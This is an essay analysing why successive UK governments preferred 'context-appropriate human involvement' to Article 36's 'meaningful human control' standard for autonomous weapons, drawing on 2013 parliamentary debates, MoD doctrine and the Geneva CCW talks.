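# Why the UK government declined the "meaningful human control" standard for weapons

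## The two standards and the people who argue over them

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. British governments and the groups campaigning for new law on such weapons agree that people must stay responsible for the use of force and cannot hand this responsibility to a machine. They disagree about what a person must know and do, and when, before a weapon strikes.

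In *Killer Robots* (2013), the British campaign group Article 36 asked for "meaningful human control" over every individual attack, meaning that people with adequate information decide on the attack, start it and are accountable for it. Since 2021 the UK Ministry of Defence (MoD) has instead used the standard of "context-appropriate human involvement", under which the kind and timing of the human role vary with the weapon and its use, and setting limits in advance can be enough. Labour kept the phrase after taking over the government in 2024, and Luke Pollard, a defence minister, used it in April 2026 in a written answer that appears in UK Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2026).

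### Between activation and strike

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation with a mandate to promote the law of armed conflict, describes how these weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or radar signals. The weapon compares the readings with a "target profile", a generalised description of, say, one type of military vehicle, and applies force when they match. The user has chosen the profile but not the particular object, and probably will not know in advance which object will trigger a strike, or exactly where and when.

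A weapon can meet the ICRC's definition without artificial intelligence. Landmines do, as do some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to hit. A missile that steers itself towards a target a person has already picked falls outside the definition, as does software that only helps a commander decide. The UK has no official definition of its own, and the MoD confirmed in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) that it did not intend to adopt one.

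People can control such a weapon by supervising it in real time or by setting operational parameters beforehand. Under real-time supervision, an operator watches the weapon as it runs and can intervene. The ICRC reports that almost all autonomous weapons now in use have such an operator. These include close-in weapon systems, the rapid-firing guns that protect ships from missiles, whose users can cancel or suspend an attack. Operational parameters limit the area, duration and type of target before the weapon is used. In March 2013, Lord Astor of Hever, a defence minister, told the House of Lords that a few naval defensive systems could run in automatic mode, with naval personnel always involved in setting the parameters (UK Parliament, *Armed Forces*, 2013).

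Supervision does little good if the weapon has to fire faster than its operator can react. Parameters work even when nobody is watching, but whoever sets them has to predict what will enter the area while the weapon is live. The MoD accepts either method in its policy statement *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). Article 36 had already argued in 2013 that every conceivable weapon would have some mission parameters, and that setting them therefore could not be sufficient control by itself.

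For most of the autonomous weapons that armed forces use today, the difference between the two standards has limited practical effect. These weapons typically target missiles, radars and warships, usually in places without civilians, and many are stationary. The ICRC sees these limits loosening. It points to swarms, AI in targeting, and offensive weapons that would strike more kinds of targets in more kinds of places. In those cases, it matters a great deal whether a decision made at launch still counts as control an hour later.

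### What the law already asks of an attacker

Both sides appeal to international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, and argue mostly about three of its duties. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality forbids an attack if its planners should expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take practical steps to check the target and spare civilians.

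All of these call for judgement about particular circumstances, which can change. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a lawful target while it does so and is protected afterwards, but a target profile based on its shape would match it at both times. A tank is an easier case, since it is a military objective by its nature and will almost certainly remain one until the strike. People are the hardest case, because a soldier lowering a rifle to surrender and one about to raise it may look much the same to a sensor. Article 36 observed in 2013 that the proportionality rule does not fix the tipping point between civilian harm and military gain, so somebody has to make a moral judgement.

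The ICRC reasons that humans have to make that judgement, and that with an autonomous weapon they can only make it before activation, since by definition no human decides anything afterwards. The user must therefore be satisfied when activating the weapon that every possible strike, anywhere in the area and at any time in the period, will be lawful, allowing for changes that a reasonable person would foresee. The ICRC thinks this is feasible only under strict constraints on the weapon and its surroundings. Its reasoning doesn't fully match either British position. The ICRC accepts judgement in advance, as the MoD does, but insists that this judgement cover each strike, which is much closer to what Article 36 wants.

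Lawyers also disagree about what counts as one attack. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that contains many of these rules, defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence, which leaves it unclear how to count them. Suppose a warship's crew sets a gun to automatic for an hour and the gun shoots at four missiles. The ICRC would count four attacks, all beginning when the crew activated the gun, because it treats each selection and engagement of a specific object as an attack. Other lawyers would count the whole hour as one. Article 36 allows that an individual attack may include several target objects, but in its view control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need timely thought about target, context and effects. Shooting at four missiles in one salvo would probably pass that test, but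 a drone that spent the day hitting vehicles in different villages would not. Anyone who proposes a rule for "each attack" has to define where one attack ends and the next begins, because IHL does not settle this.

Another safeguard applies before a weapon enters service. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The campaign group Article 36 took its name from this provision. The MoD carries out these "Article 36 reviews" but, as the group noted in 2013, does not publish them. A weapon that passes review can still be used unlawfully. Lord Astor told the Lords that rules of engagement still govern the use of an approved weapon and can be stricter than the law; those rules are also confidential.

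Machine learning makes the reviewer's job harder, because a system's output may be impossible to explain, or its behaviour may change after activation. The ICRC holds that a weapon whose effects its user cannot understand, predict or explain is indiscriminate by nature, and so already illegal.

### The parties and the forum

Article 36 is a small member of a larger coalition, but it supplied the phrase "meaningful human control". It describes itself as a specialist non-profit organisation that works to reduce harm from weapons. It called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots in March 2012, a year before it published its standard. It has also had some contact with the government through its co-founder Richard Moyes, who sat on the MoD's advisory panel on AI ethics in 2022, although the MoD recorded that the panel had no part in making policy on lethal autonomous weapons.

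The coalition is the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now usually called Stop Killer Robots, which non-governmental organisations founded in 2013 to seek a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch, an international organisation that investigates human rights abuses, was among the founders. Another member from the beginning was the United Nations Association – UK (UNA-UK), which dates from 1945 and lobbies for British action at the UN (Donaldson, Carver and Allde, 2018, *Killer robots*). The campaign's British members sometimes respond jointly, as they did to the MoD's 2022 policy in *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*. Drone Wars UK, which researches and campaigns on armed drones, has pressed the MoD over military AI more broadly, and its article *Proceed with caution* (2023) covers a House of Lords inquiry into the subject.

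On the government side, the MoD writes the policy and doctrine, reviews the weapons, and answers most of the questions in Parliament. The Foreign Office deals with treaties. In March 2013, for example, the MP Martin Caton asked the Foreign Secretary whether the UK would call for an international ban. The two departments rely on each other's statements. In November 2014, Lord Astor answered a question about MoD policy by citing a Foreign Office minister's speech from the previous year, according to UK Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2014).

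Most of the international argument has taken place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty in force since 1983 whose five protocols ban or restrict particular kinds of weapon. One protocol banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies used them widely, and campaigners often cite it as a precedent. The CCW has 128 states parties (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). They began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and in 2016 set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met on the subject in November 2017.

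The CCW works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) argued that the group's draft text was a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations, but that November the states parties failed to start any. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and that the conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status it left open. Article 36 had already given up on this route. *Why the new UK government should support a treaty on autonomous weapons* (Minor, 2024) urged the incoming Labour government to back negotiations through the UN General Assembly, where willing states could go ahead without Russia.

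### What "declining the standard" could mean

It is easy to check whether a government avoids the words "meaningful human control", but this shows little about its position, because a minister can use the words and mean something looser than Article 36 does.

A government might instead reject Article 36's test, which requires human judgement about each attack and its particular target, place and effects. It does so if it holds that earlier decisions about design, area or duration can provide all the control an attack needs. It can still sincerely promise human control, because the disagreement is about what control consists of.

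Refusing a legal rule is also separate from refusing the test. A defence ministry could order its own forces to apply the test to every attack and still oppose a treaty that made it binding. A state could also support a treaty without adopting Article 36's formula, such as the one the ICRC proposes. That treaty would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. It would restrict the rest by limiting targets, duration, scale and area, and by requiring effective human supervision.

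The UK's record differs on the words, the test and the treaty, and a reason for refusing one may not be a reason for refusing another. For instance, the speed of an incoming missile is a serious objection to requiring a new human decision every time a ship's gun fires. But it isn't a reason for a minister to choose one phrase over another, and it would be an objection to a treaty only if the treaty contained that requirement.

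The official wordings below come from two House of Lords exchanges and two MoD publications. Lord Astor spoke for the MoD in the March 2013 exchange, and Baroness Goldie in the November 2021 exchange, which is recorded in UK Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021).

| Year | Who used it | Wording | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | Lord Astor of Hever, defence minister | "the operation of weapons systems will always—always—be under human control" | UK Parliament |
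| 2021 | Baroness Goldie, defence minister | UK forces do not use "systems that employ lethal force without context-appropriate human involvement" | UK Parliament |
| 2022 | MoD, policy statement | "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets"; in an annex, "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" | UK Ministry of Defence |
| 2024 | MoD, reply to a House of Lords committee | "meaningful human control, exercised through context-appropriate human involvement" | UK Ministry of Defence |

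## 2013: Article 36's proposal and the ministers' promise of human control

Article 36's 2013 paper responded to two official positions that were hard to reconcile. On 26 March, Lord Astor had promised the House of Lords that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control". Two years earlier, in a doctrine note on drones, the MoD had argued that an aircraft could lawfully find and attack targets using only its own sensors. If both were policy, it was unclear what the government meant by "control".

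### The pledge and the doctrine note

Astor gave his promise at the end of an answer about ship defences. Lord West of Spithead, a retired admiral, had asked whether the MoD was giving up on autonomous systems for close-range defence against missiles, torpedoes and aircraft. He thought such systems had considerable merit. According to UK Parliament's record, Astor distinguished automatic systems from fully autonomous ones. An automatic system reacts to a few kinds of stimulus in the same way each time, like a gearbox that changes gear at a certain speed. A fully autonomous system would use artificial intelligence to make high-level decisions in complex surroundings, and the result might be impossible to predict in detail. Astor made no exception in his promise for the naval defences that can run in automatic mode, so presumably he thought they were already under human control.

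He had been more guarded in a written answer on 7 March, which Article 36 quotes, saying that no planned "offensive" system would be able to attack targets without involving a human in the command decision. That wording leaves out defensive systems. On 26 March he also said that the MoD "currently" had no intention of developing systems that operate without human intervention, which described its plans at the time but made no lasting commitment.

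The doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence's *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), is mostly about the cost, classification and airworthiness of drones, but its chapter on law and ethics contains the passage that worried Article 36. The MoD imagined a drone that patrols an area, looks for a particular type of target and reports what it finds, so that a person can authorise an attack. It would be "only a small technical step", the MoD wrote, to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without a person's authorisation. This would be "entirely legal" if somebody could show that the controlling system properly assessed military necessity, humanity, distinction and proportionality, and that the attack satisfied the rules of engagement.

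That condition is demanding, as the MoD acknowledged in its next paragraph. It said that distinction and proportionality call for sophisticated judgement, which would probably require artificial intelligence that most estimates put five to fifteen years away. Until then, people would probably have to keep intervening at key stages of armed missions, apart from some niche tasks. The MoD thought some autonomous operation was already achievable where targets were easy to tell apart and had little clutter around them, but it expected future drones to work in crowded cities and coastal waters. It also said it had no current intention of taking humans out of the chain of command over weapons.

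But some weapons had already passed legal review. The Ministry of Defence cited Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun, and C-RAM, which shoots down incoming rockets, shells and mortar rounds, both of which were in use in Afghanistan. The MoD argued that a human could not react to incoming fire in time, and that the damage C-RAM prevented in automatic mode justified any collateral damage it was likely to cause. So by 2011 the MoD accepted that a weapon could comply with the law even though no person chose the object it fired at.

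The note's authority is debatable. According to its preface, it does not describe a position of consensus. In *Joint Doctrine Note 2/11*, a review for the RAF's journal, Shields explained that such notes go through less rigorous staffing than formal doctrine so that they can come out quickly. But the Chiefs of Staff directed the note's publication, and ministers had no comprehensive policy to replace it. The note also contains more doubt than its best-known sentence suggests. The MoD expected weapons to become less predictable as missions grew longer and more complex. It concluded that whoever was legally responsible would have to supervise such missions throughout, over a data link to the aircraft. Article 36 did not quote that passage, although it is closer to the group's own view than anything else in the note.

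### What Article 36 asked for

Article 36 published its paper on 19 April 2013, four days before the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London. The group welcomed Astor's promise and asked the government to say what it involved. It also gave its own three-part answer, which it described as a minimum.

First, the operator and the planners of an attack must know enough about the target area, the mission's objectives, and why a specific object has been suggested as a target. They must also know what the weapon will do there, both immediately and in the longer term. Second, a human operator must take a positive action to start the attack, which seems to exclude a weapon that fires unless someone stops it. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for its outcome.

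Suppose that one morning someone launches the drone from the MoD's example to destroy a certain type of vehicle, and it finds one that afternoon. A person took a positive action, at least at launch, and a person is accountable, since the MoD held that legal responsibility stays with whoever last authorised the activity. But nobody knew at launch which vehicle the drone would find or who would be standing beside it. The drone most clearly fails the information requirement, however well its software works.

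The launch counts as starting the attack only if the whole day's flight is one attack, which is why Article 36 insisted on human control over individual attacks. It gave the point two sentences in its 2013 paper and set out the legal argument three years later in a background paper for diplomats (Article 36, 2016). Additional Protocol I puts its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which must mean people. An attack has to be directed at a specific military objective that offers a military advantage in the circumstances at the time, and there should be a way to cancel or suspend the attack if things change. Article 36 concluded that a machine may not go on from one attack to the next unless a person makes a fresh legal judgement each time and has the means to act on it.

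The group also worried that the meaning of "attack" could be stretched. If commanders judged a large operation only as a whole, they might find its effects acceptable even if some strikes within it were unlawful by themselves. A weapon that can run for days over a wide area gives its users a motive to treat everything it does as a single attack. Article 36 saw its standard as a way to keep legal judgement at the most local level. The argument is persuasive about the danger, but the standard is only as strict as the definition of an attack, which IHL does not settle.

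Article 36 thought that setting limits on such a weapon's mission was "clearly not sufficient" by itself for human control. Humans would set some parameters for any autonomous weapon, so this condition could not distinguish controlled weapons from uncontrolled ones. It thought the tightness of the limits mattered, but the MoD's note did not explain how narrowly to define the signs of a valid target or the place and time in which the weapon could search for one.

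In 2016 Article 36 explained some of its reasoning. In any given environment, the user can predict less when the weapon covers a larger area or runs for longer. People and objects come and go, and the commander's intentions may change after launch. The environment also matters, since a large stretch of sea may be easier to understand than a small area on land. Article 36 therefore accepted that parameters contribute to control when they are narrow enough for the user to foresee what the weapon will hit.

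The 2013 paper was less clear about weapons already in service. Article 36 mentioned ship-mounted anti-missile guns and "sensor-fuzed" munitions, which detect a target and fire at it by themselves. It reported the usual argument for them, that the operator understands the sensor and controls where and for how long it works, but did not say whether they passed its test. A sceptical official could reasonably have wondered whether the proposal would ban the guns on the Navy's ships.

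Article 36 also rejected the MoD's idea that distinction and proportionality are problems a machine might one day solve, calling it a "rather naïve" view of the law. In its view, the rules have force because people who are free to break them choose to follow them, and the law develops as people argue about how to apply it. A machine that made the same decisions would still change the nature of the law. This objection doesn't depend on machines making mistakes, so better software cannot resolve it. It will persuade only people who already think that the law demands human judgement as well as lawful results.

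### Where the phrase came from

The expression "human control" is older than "meaningful human control". *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, found it in a 2010 statement by experts whom the International Committee for Robot Arms Control had convened in Berlin. It also appears in the US directive of November 2012. Article 36 had been campaigning without the longer phrase. Its *Ban autonomous armed robots* (March 2012) argued by analogy with landmines. A mine explodes when someone steps on it, and an armed robot might fire in much the same way when its infra-red camera picked up a certain shape.

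UNIDIR credits the full term to Article 36 and cites the April 2013 paper. In an essay published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, a writer who helped originate the concept says Richard Moyes coined the term that year. Neither account mentions an earlier use.

The campaign group Article 36 shares its name with Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the duty to review new weapons, which has caused some confusion. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* also traces the term to the 2013 paper, but wrongly treats it as a reference to the treaty article. The group did discuss those legal reviews, and argued that the MoD could hardly conduct them without deciding how much human involvement a weapon needs. But its standard is about how people conduct each attack, long after the weapon has been reviewed.

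At the campaign's launch, Article 36's director, Thomas Nash, called for a "watertight policy requiring meaningful human control over every individual attack", according to the International Business Times' *Rage Against The Machines*. Moyes told the same outlet that clearer rules were necessary because ministers promised human control while MoD doctrine accepted that fully autonomous weapons could be legal.

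### From Geneva to the Commons

The government had its first chance to respond on 30 May 2013, at the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva. Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, had written a report on "lethal autonomous robotics". He asked states to adopt national moratoriums, commit to following humanitarian and human rights law in all their work on robotic weapons, be open about how they review weapons, and join an international debate. Wareham (2013), in *Report on outreach on the UN report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, transcribed the statements that followed for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Speaking for the UK, Chris Lomax said that existing international law was "sufficient to regulate the use of such systems", so the UK had no plans to call for or support a ban. He also thought the Human Rights Council was the wrong place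 to discuss the subject.

In Article 36's *UK out of step with international debate on killer robots* (2013), Nash called it "meaningless and even disingenuous" for the government to declare the rules sufficient before any public or parliamentary debate. Less than three weeks later, on the night of 17 June, Nia Griffith, a Labour MP and vice-chair of an all-party group on weapons and the protection of civilians, opened a half-hour debate in the Commons. Hansard (2013), the official record of Parliament, has the full text.

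Griffith used the common international definition of autonomous weapons, under which they operate without human intervention once activated. Her moral objection was that these weapons would put more distance between people and the killing they do, so that nobody would feel the weight of the decision. Her legal objections were that it was unclear who would be responsible if a person switched the robot on but nobody decided on the particular strike, and that machines might never be able to make the judgements about context and value that distinction and proportionality require. She also feared that governments might go to war more readily if they risked fewer of their own soldiers, and that others might hack the machines or turn them against the state that owned them.

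She asked the government to support a moratorium until states had agreed on rules, and to explain its pledge of human control. She said an MoD minister had rejected a similar request the previous December, when her colleague Kevan Jones proposed a code for drones that would include acceptable levels of automation. The minister had cited operational security.

Alistair Burt replied for the Foreign Office. He had read Griffith's speech in advance and told the House that her definition was correct. He repeated Astor's pledge and strengthened it slightly, calling human control "an absolute guarantee" that people would oversee British weapons and answer for their use. He said the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any.

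Nobody in the debate used the phrase "meaningful human control", so Burt did not decline it, but he did address the underlying question of how much human control the government thought sufficient. He promised that every target would be positively identified as lawful, and that there would be an "appropriate level" of command over choosing and attacking it. He did not say who or what would identify the targets, or what level was appropriate.

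### Paul Flynn's question

Paul Flynn, another Labour MP, had heard a peer with long naval experience describe a weapon already in use that worked entirely automatically once someone had set its parameters. Flynn asked how it differed from the fully autonomous weapons that Burt said the UK would not build.

Burt said he had discussed this with officials, and that "it is the setting of the parameters that is the human element". He gave the example of missiles coming at a British ship, and said nobody would need to press a button each second to fire back because the system would do so automatically within its parameters. Lethal autonomous robotics, he said, would be "a step beyond that, which no one has reached". He then read out Griffith's definition again.

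However, the definition fits the ship's weapon, which selects and engages incoming missiles without further human intervention once the crew has activated it. According to Wareham, the US delegate had conceded in Geneva on 30 May that some existing weapons met the basic definition in Heyns's report, and had named the ship-based Aegis and land-based Patriot missile defences, which can run in an autonomous mode under human supervision. Burt thought American attitudes were very similar to Britain's, but the two governments had made opposite statements about whether such weapons already existed.

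He could have defended the distinction another way, with Astor's gearbox comparison: the ship's weapon follows fixed rules, while an autonomous one would work out for itself what to do. The MoD's 2011 note draws the same line, reserving "autonomous" for machines with something like human understanding, a threshold that campaigners later attacked. This difference affects how predictable a weapon is. But it concerns how the machine decides, and Burt had accepted Griffith's definition, which concerns whether a person intervenes.

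His answer also differs from Article 36's test, though the naval example makes this hard to see. A gun firing at one salvo of missiles over open water would probably pass the test, since its crew know roughly what it will shoot at, where and when. Few people would object to it either, which is perhaps why officials like the example (the MoD used missile defence again in 2022, with hypersonic missiles as the threat). The difference matters when the parameters are loose. A human also sets the parameters for a drone with a day's fuel, a whole district to search and a type of vehicle to look for, so if setting them is the human element, the drone has one too. Burt did not indicate how narrow the limits had to be, and Article 36 had said two months earlier that without such limits the promise of control meant little.

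The following year, UNIDIR similarly described a school of thought that holds that good design and reliable performance can provide enough control without a human in the loop for each attack. It cited the US directive and the British pledge that weapons would always be under human control as variations on that approach. Campaigners had welcomed the pledge as a basis for their own standard, but Burt's answer to Flynn suggests that UNIDIR's reading was closer to what ministers meant.

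### Why Burt refused a moratorium

Burt's main stated reason was that IHL was enough. He told the House that its drafters had designed it to withstand changes in technology, and that the Geneva Conventions and their protocols were "sufficiently robust" to regulate the development and use of these weapons. Britain applies the law through targeting policy, the rules of engagement and legal reviews under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. Tessa Munt, a Liberal Democrat whose party was then in the governing coalition, argued that the law's drafters had never contemplated fully autonomous weapons, so only an explicit ban would be enough. She also asked what would stop British companies from developing such weapons for export, and Burt replied that they would not meet the export criteria.

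Burt's other reason was that the UK had already "unilaterally decided" on a restrictive policy and had no plans "at present" to develop the weapons. However, it did not intend to formalise this policy as a national moratorium. Article 36 found the government's refusal inconsistent, since a government that had rejected the weapons so firmly would lose little by putting its decision in writing.

Griffith had said that the UK was the only state to oppose a moratorium, and Burt disputed her account of Geneva. The record partly supports him. The claim comes from Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, but in the transcript Lomax rejects a ban and doesn't mention a moratorium. Wareham says only that the UK was alone in openly opposing a ban. Burt was also right that many states had expressed no view on a moratorium. Wareham's summary lists Sierra Leone and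 Cuba as supporters and says Pakistan wanted a full ban. This is a fair reply to the charge that Britain was isolated, but the UK could have adopted a national moratorium without other states' support.

A passage near the end of Burt's speech explains the refusal better. He said British policy was in places "more restrictive than the legal freedoms allowed", which he considered prudent. But nobody could know how the technology would develop, and it would be wrong to deny the armed forces "legitimate and effective capabilities". The government must therefore "reserve the right to develop and use technology as it evolves", within the law. Article 36 overlooked this passage when it wrote afterwards that Burt had given no reason against a moratorium except his guess about other countries' support. Burt did not expressly connect the passage to the moratorium, but it contains the only consideration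 he raised that would make a government keep its restraint informal, because a policy is easier to change than a public commitment.

### Would existing law prevent these weapons?

The government's case depended heavily on existing law, which Burt described in two ways. Griffith had said that robots "may never" be able to meet the requirements of IHL. "She is absolutely correct; they will not," Burt replied, and said that existing law should therefore prevent their development. Elsewhere in the speech he said that the law was robust enough to regulate their development and use. He had said in a written answer in March, which Article 36 quotes, that the law was sufficient to regulate the use of such weapons, without suggesting that it ruled them out.

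If the law prevented these weapons, there would be no use of them to regulate. Article 36 welcomed "will not" as a much stronger barrier than the position Lomax had presented in Geneva, and asked the government which it meant. UNA-UK's *Parliamentary debate* pointed out that it was also odd to say there were no plans "at present" for weapons that could never be lawful.

The 2011 note makes the stronger claim harder to defend. In it, the MoD described an aircraft that met Griffith's definition and said flying it would be entirely legal if its system could properly apply the principles of IHL. Burt did not mention this passage or disown the note, though he could have disowned it because it was never a consensus position.

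He may have been thinking of the technology of the day. The two statements would then agree, because the MoD also believed that no machine in 2011 could make the necessary judgements outside the simplest settings. But the law would then prevent the weapons only until the technology improved, and the MoD had reported that many experts expected this within fifteen years. Or he may have meant a machine more sophisticated than the MoD's drone, one that forms its own intentions. In that case his assurance didn't cover the drone, which was the weapon that had alarmed Article 36.

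The weaker reading fits most of what the government said in 2013. On this reading, the law forbids any weapon that its users cannot direct at lawful targets or whose effects they cannot limit as the rules require, so autonomous weapons would be illegal only for as long as they fail those tests. Burt's references to "legal freedoms" wider than British policy and to reserving the right to use new technology would make very little sense on the other reading.

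Article 36 argued that if the government believed existing law already ruled out fully autonomous weapons, it should say so and support a treaty that made this explicit, and that if it believed the law allowed them, the case for a new treaty was even stronger. The second point would persuade only someone who wanted the weapons ruled out permanently. Burt had said that he shared the concern about them, but he did not go as far as wanting them permanently ruled out.

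## 2014 to 2020: the phrase at the Geneva weapons talks

Article 36 took its phrase to Geneva in May 2014, when the CCW's members first met to discuss autonomous weapons. In *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 15 May 2014*, Nash (2014) told them that IHL obliges human commanders to judge the legality of each attack. He advised them to be wary of any suggestion that a weapon could make this judgement.

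The phrase drew growing interest. In *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum to delegates, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic counted at least nine states that had spoken about human control at the 2014 meeting and at least 27 in 2015. The UK is on neither list. The count covers only statements that the UN posted online, and it is a better measure of interest than of agreement, since the 2015 list includes France and Israel, which both thought the phrase too vague.

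Some states that welcomed the phrase did not accept Article 36's test. *Keeping Control* (Kayser and Denk, 2017), a survey of European positions for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, reports that the Netherlands saw meaningful human control as crucial to deciding whether a weapon was legal. But the Dutch government thought people exercised this control in a "wider loop", by programming the type of target and deciding to deploy the weapon. After that, the weapon could select the specific target with nobody able to stop it.

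Russia used the phrase too. According to *Bombing, burning, and killer robots* (2015), a report by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will on that November's CCW meeting, the Russian delegation was pleased that the year's talks had "reaffirmed the importance of upholding meaningful human control". The delegation also argued that any action would be premature. A government could evidently use the phrase without giving much up, so the UK's hesitation about it needs explaining.

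### What each word was for

In *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016), Moyes wrote that the phrase expresses the core element that growing autonomy in weapons challenges. UNIDIR found the earlier expression, a human "in the loop", somewhat ambiguous, and thought "control" was more precise than that and less passive than "judgment". "Meaningful" refers to the quality of the control. Article 36 told MPs in *Roundtable meeting ahead of the CCW meeting on ‘lethal autonomous weapons systems’* (2015) that control has to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer prompts them. In the full phrase, "meaningful human control over individual attacks", the last three words implicitly make people responsible for the decisions in each attack.

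In April 2015, Article 36's *Remarks to session on 'Characteristics of LAWS'* (LAWS are "lethal autonomous weapon systems", the CCW's term) told delegates that a state that cannot demonstrate meaningful human control over a weapon should neither develop nor use it. The group thought this control would be very difficult to demonstrate for a fully autonomous system, so requiring it would lead towards a ban. Kayser and Denk quote a French complaint that the concept "contradicts the very notion of full autonomy". Article 36 would have agreed, and thought this was a reason to adopt the concept.

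The phrase also helped negotiators avoid a problem that had held them up. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out in *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems* that states had struggled to distinguish automatic from autonomous weapons. With this phrase, states could instead discuss what kinds and levels of control people ought to have over weapons in general. Amoroso and Tamburrini also thought its "constructive ambiguity" might help states with different positions find common ground. But the same ambiguity had a drawback, because it let Russia and the Netherlands endorse the phrase on their own terms.

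### Human Rights Watch's case for control

In their memorandum, Human Rights Watch and IHRC gave the fullest argument from these years for making human control a legal requirement. They asked for control over individual attacks, "not simply overall operations", and for a treaty banning weapons that lack it.

Its moral argument begins with "prudential judgment", the ability to apply broad principles and past experience to a particular situation. Human Rights Watch and IHRC doubted that any amount of data could give a machine this ability. People also feel the weight of killing and can empathise with their targets. This may restrain them, but only if they decide whom to attack and when. Finally, a machine cannot understand the value of the life it takes, so letting it make the decision offends human dignity.

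Better software would not resolve the objection about dignity. But artillery crews often fire at map coordinates without considering the individuals they kill, and it isn't obvious that this respects the victims' dignity any more than a machine's decision would. Proponents of the objection need to explain what a human decision adds when the human is so far away.

Human Rights Watch and IHRC made familiar legal arguments about distinction and proportionality. Soldiers often have to read tone of voice or body language to tell whether somebody is a lawful target, and the law judges proportionality by what a reasonable commander would have done. The two groups also relied on the Martens Clause, a provision dating from 1899 under which people in situations not covered by treaties remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". They also cited the African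 Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which wrote in a 2015 general comment on the right to life that any machine autonomy in selecting human targets should be subject to meaningful human control.

The argument about accountability is that courts cannot usefully punish a machine, which doesn't suffer and cannot form a criminal intention, and would struggle to convict its commander. The commander would not have chosen the unlawful strike. A superior is liable for a subordinate's crime only after failing to prevent or punish it, and a commander usually could do neither with a robot. If the law required meaningful human control, somebody would have chosen when to fire on the target and could be held responsible for it. The law could also make it a crime to use a weapon without such control, whether or not the weapon did anything unlawful.

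The UK was less worried about a gap in accountability. Kayser and Denk quote a British statement that humans must always control the decision to deploy a weapon, and that responsibility must initially lie with whoever makes that decision. An advisory report that the Dutch government had adopted as policy likewise found no gap as long as humans decide to deploy the weapon, though it acknowledged that deciding to deploy it doesn't involve deciding to attack a specific target.

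Switzerland's more careful answer was that whether a gap exists depends on the state of mind the crime requires. If a commander launches a weapon knowing that it might mistake a bus for a troop carrier, and it does, a court could convict the commander of an offence that requires only recklessness, but probably not of one that requires intent. The British answer identifies who is responsible but doesn't show that a court could convict them.

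Human Rights Watch and IHRC also looked for precedents to show that control was a workable legal concept. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits anti-personnel mines that the victim sets off, but not those that a soldier detonates by remote control. In 2007 the International Court of Justice ruled that holding a state responsible for crimes by an armed group it supports required effective control, or instructions, in each operation where the crimes happened, not just influence over the group's actions in general. This test resembles the demand for control over each attack, although the court was assigning responsibility afterwards rather than setting rules for how to fight.

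One of their precedents supports the British position at least as well. A 1907 Hague convention allows navies to lay unanchored contact mines if the mines become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control. During that hour, a time limit takes the place of control, which is how operational parameters work.

### Control over what?

UNIDIR noticed in 2014 that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks" from the end of Article 36's phrase. Without them, the phrase could refer to control over a weapon system, over its critical functions (acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets) or over each attack. UNIDIR thought any of these readings might be valid, but that speakers had to specify which they meant.

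An operator can control a weapon in one sense but not in another. For example, a drone might search a district for armoured vehicles and have a recall button. Its operator controls the drone, since they can recall it, but doesn't control which targets it selects. Whether the operator controls each attack depends on what they can see, whether they have time to use the button, and whether a day of strikes counts as one attack or several.

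The campaigners were inconsistent about what humans should control. Human Rights Watch and IHRC defined the phrase as control over selecting and engaging targets, and shortly afterwards called for control over individual attacks. Even Article 36, in its April 2015 remarks, spoke of control "over a weapon system". They probably thought these were equivalent, because in their view a person who controls an attack must control the choice of target. But a government that wanted to accept the phrase and avoid the test could have chosen the first reading and pointed to the recall button.

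UNIDIR also asked what would happen if an enemy jammed the link to a weapon, or if two advanced forces fought at a speed that people could not follow. Armed forces find autonomy especially attractive when they lose contact with a weapon. UNIDIR had no answer, and it presented the concept as a way to approach these questions rather than solve them.

### The American preference for "judgment"

The United States already had alternative wording in its 2012 directive, which requires autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". At the November 2015 meeting, the American delegation objected that meaningful human control was "too narrow" and, Reaching Critical Will reports, that it amounted to a ban on autonomous weapons.

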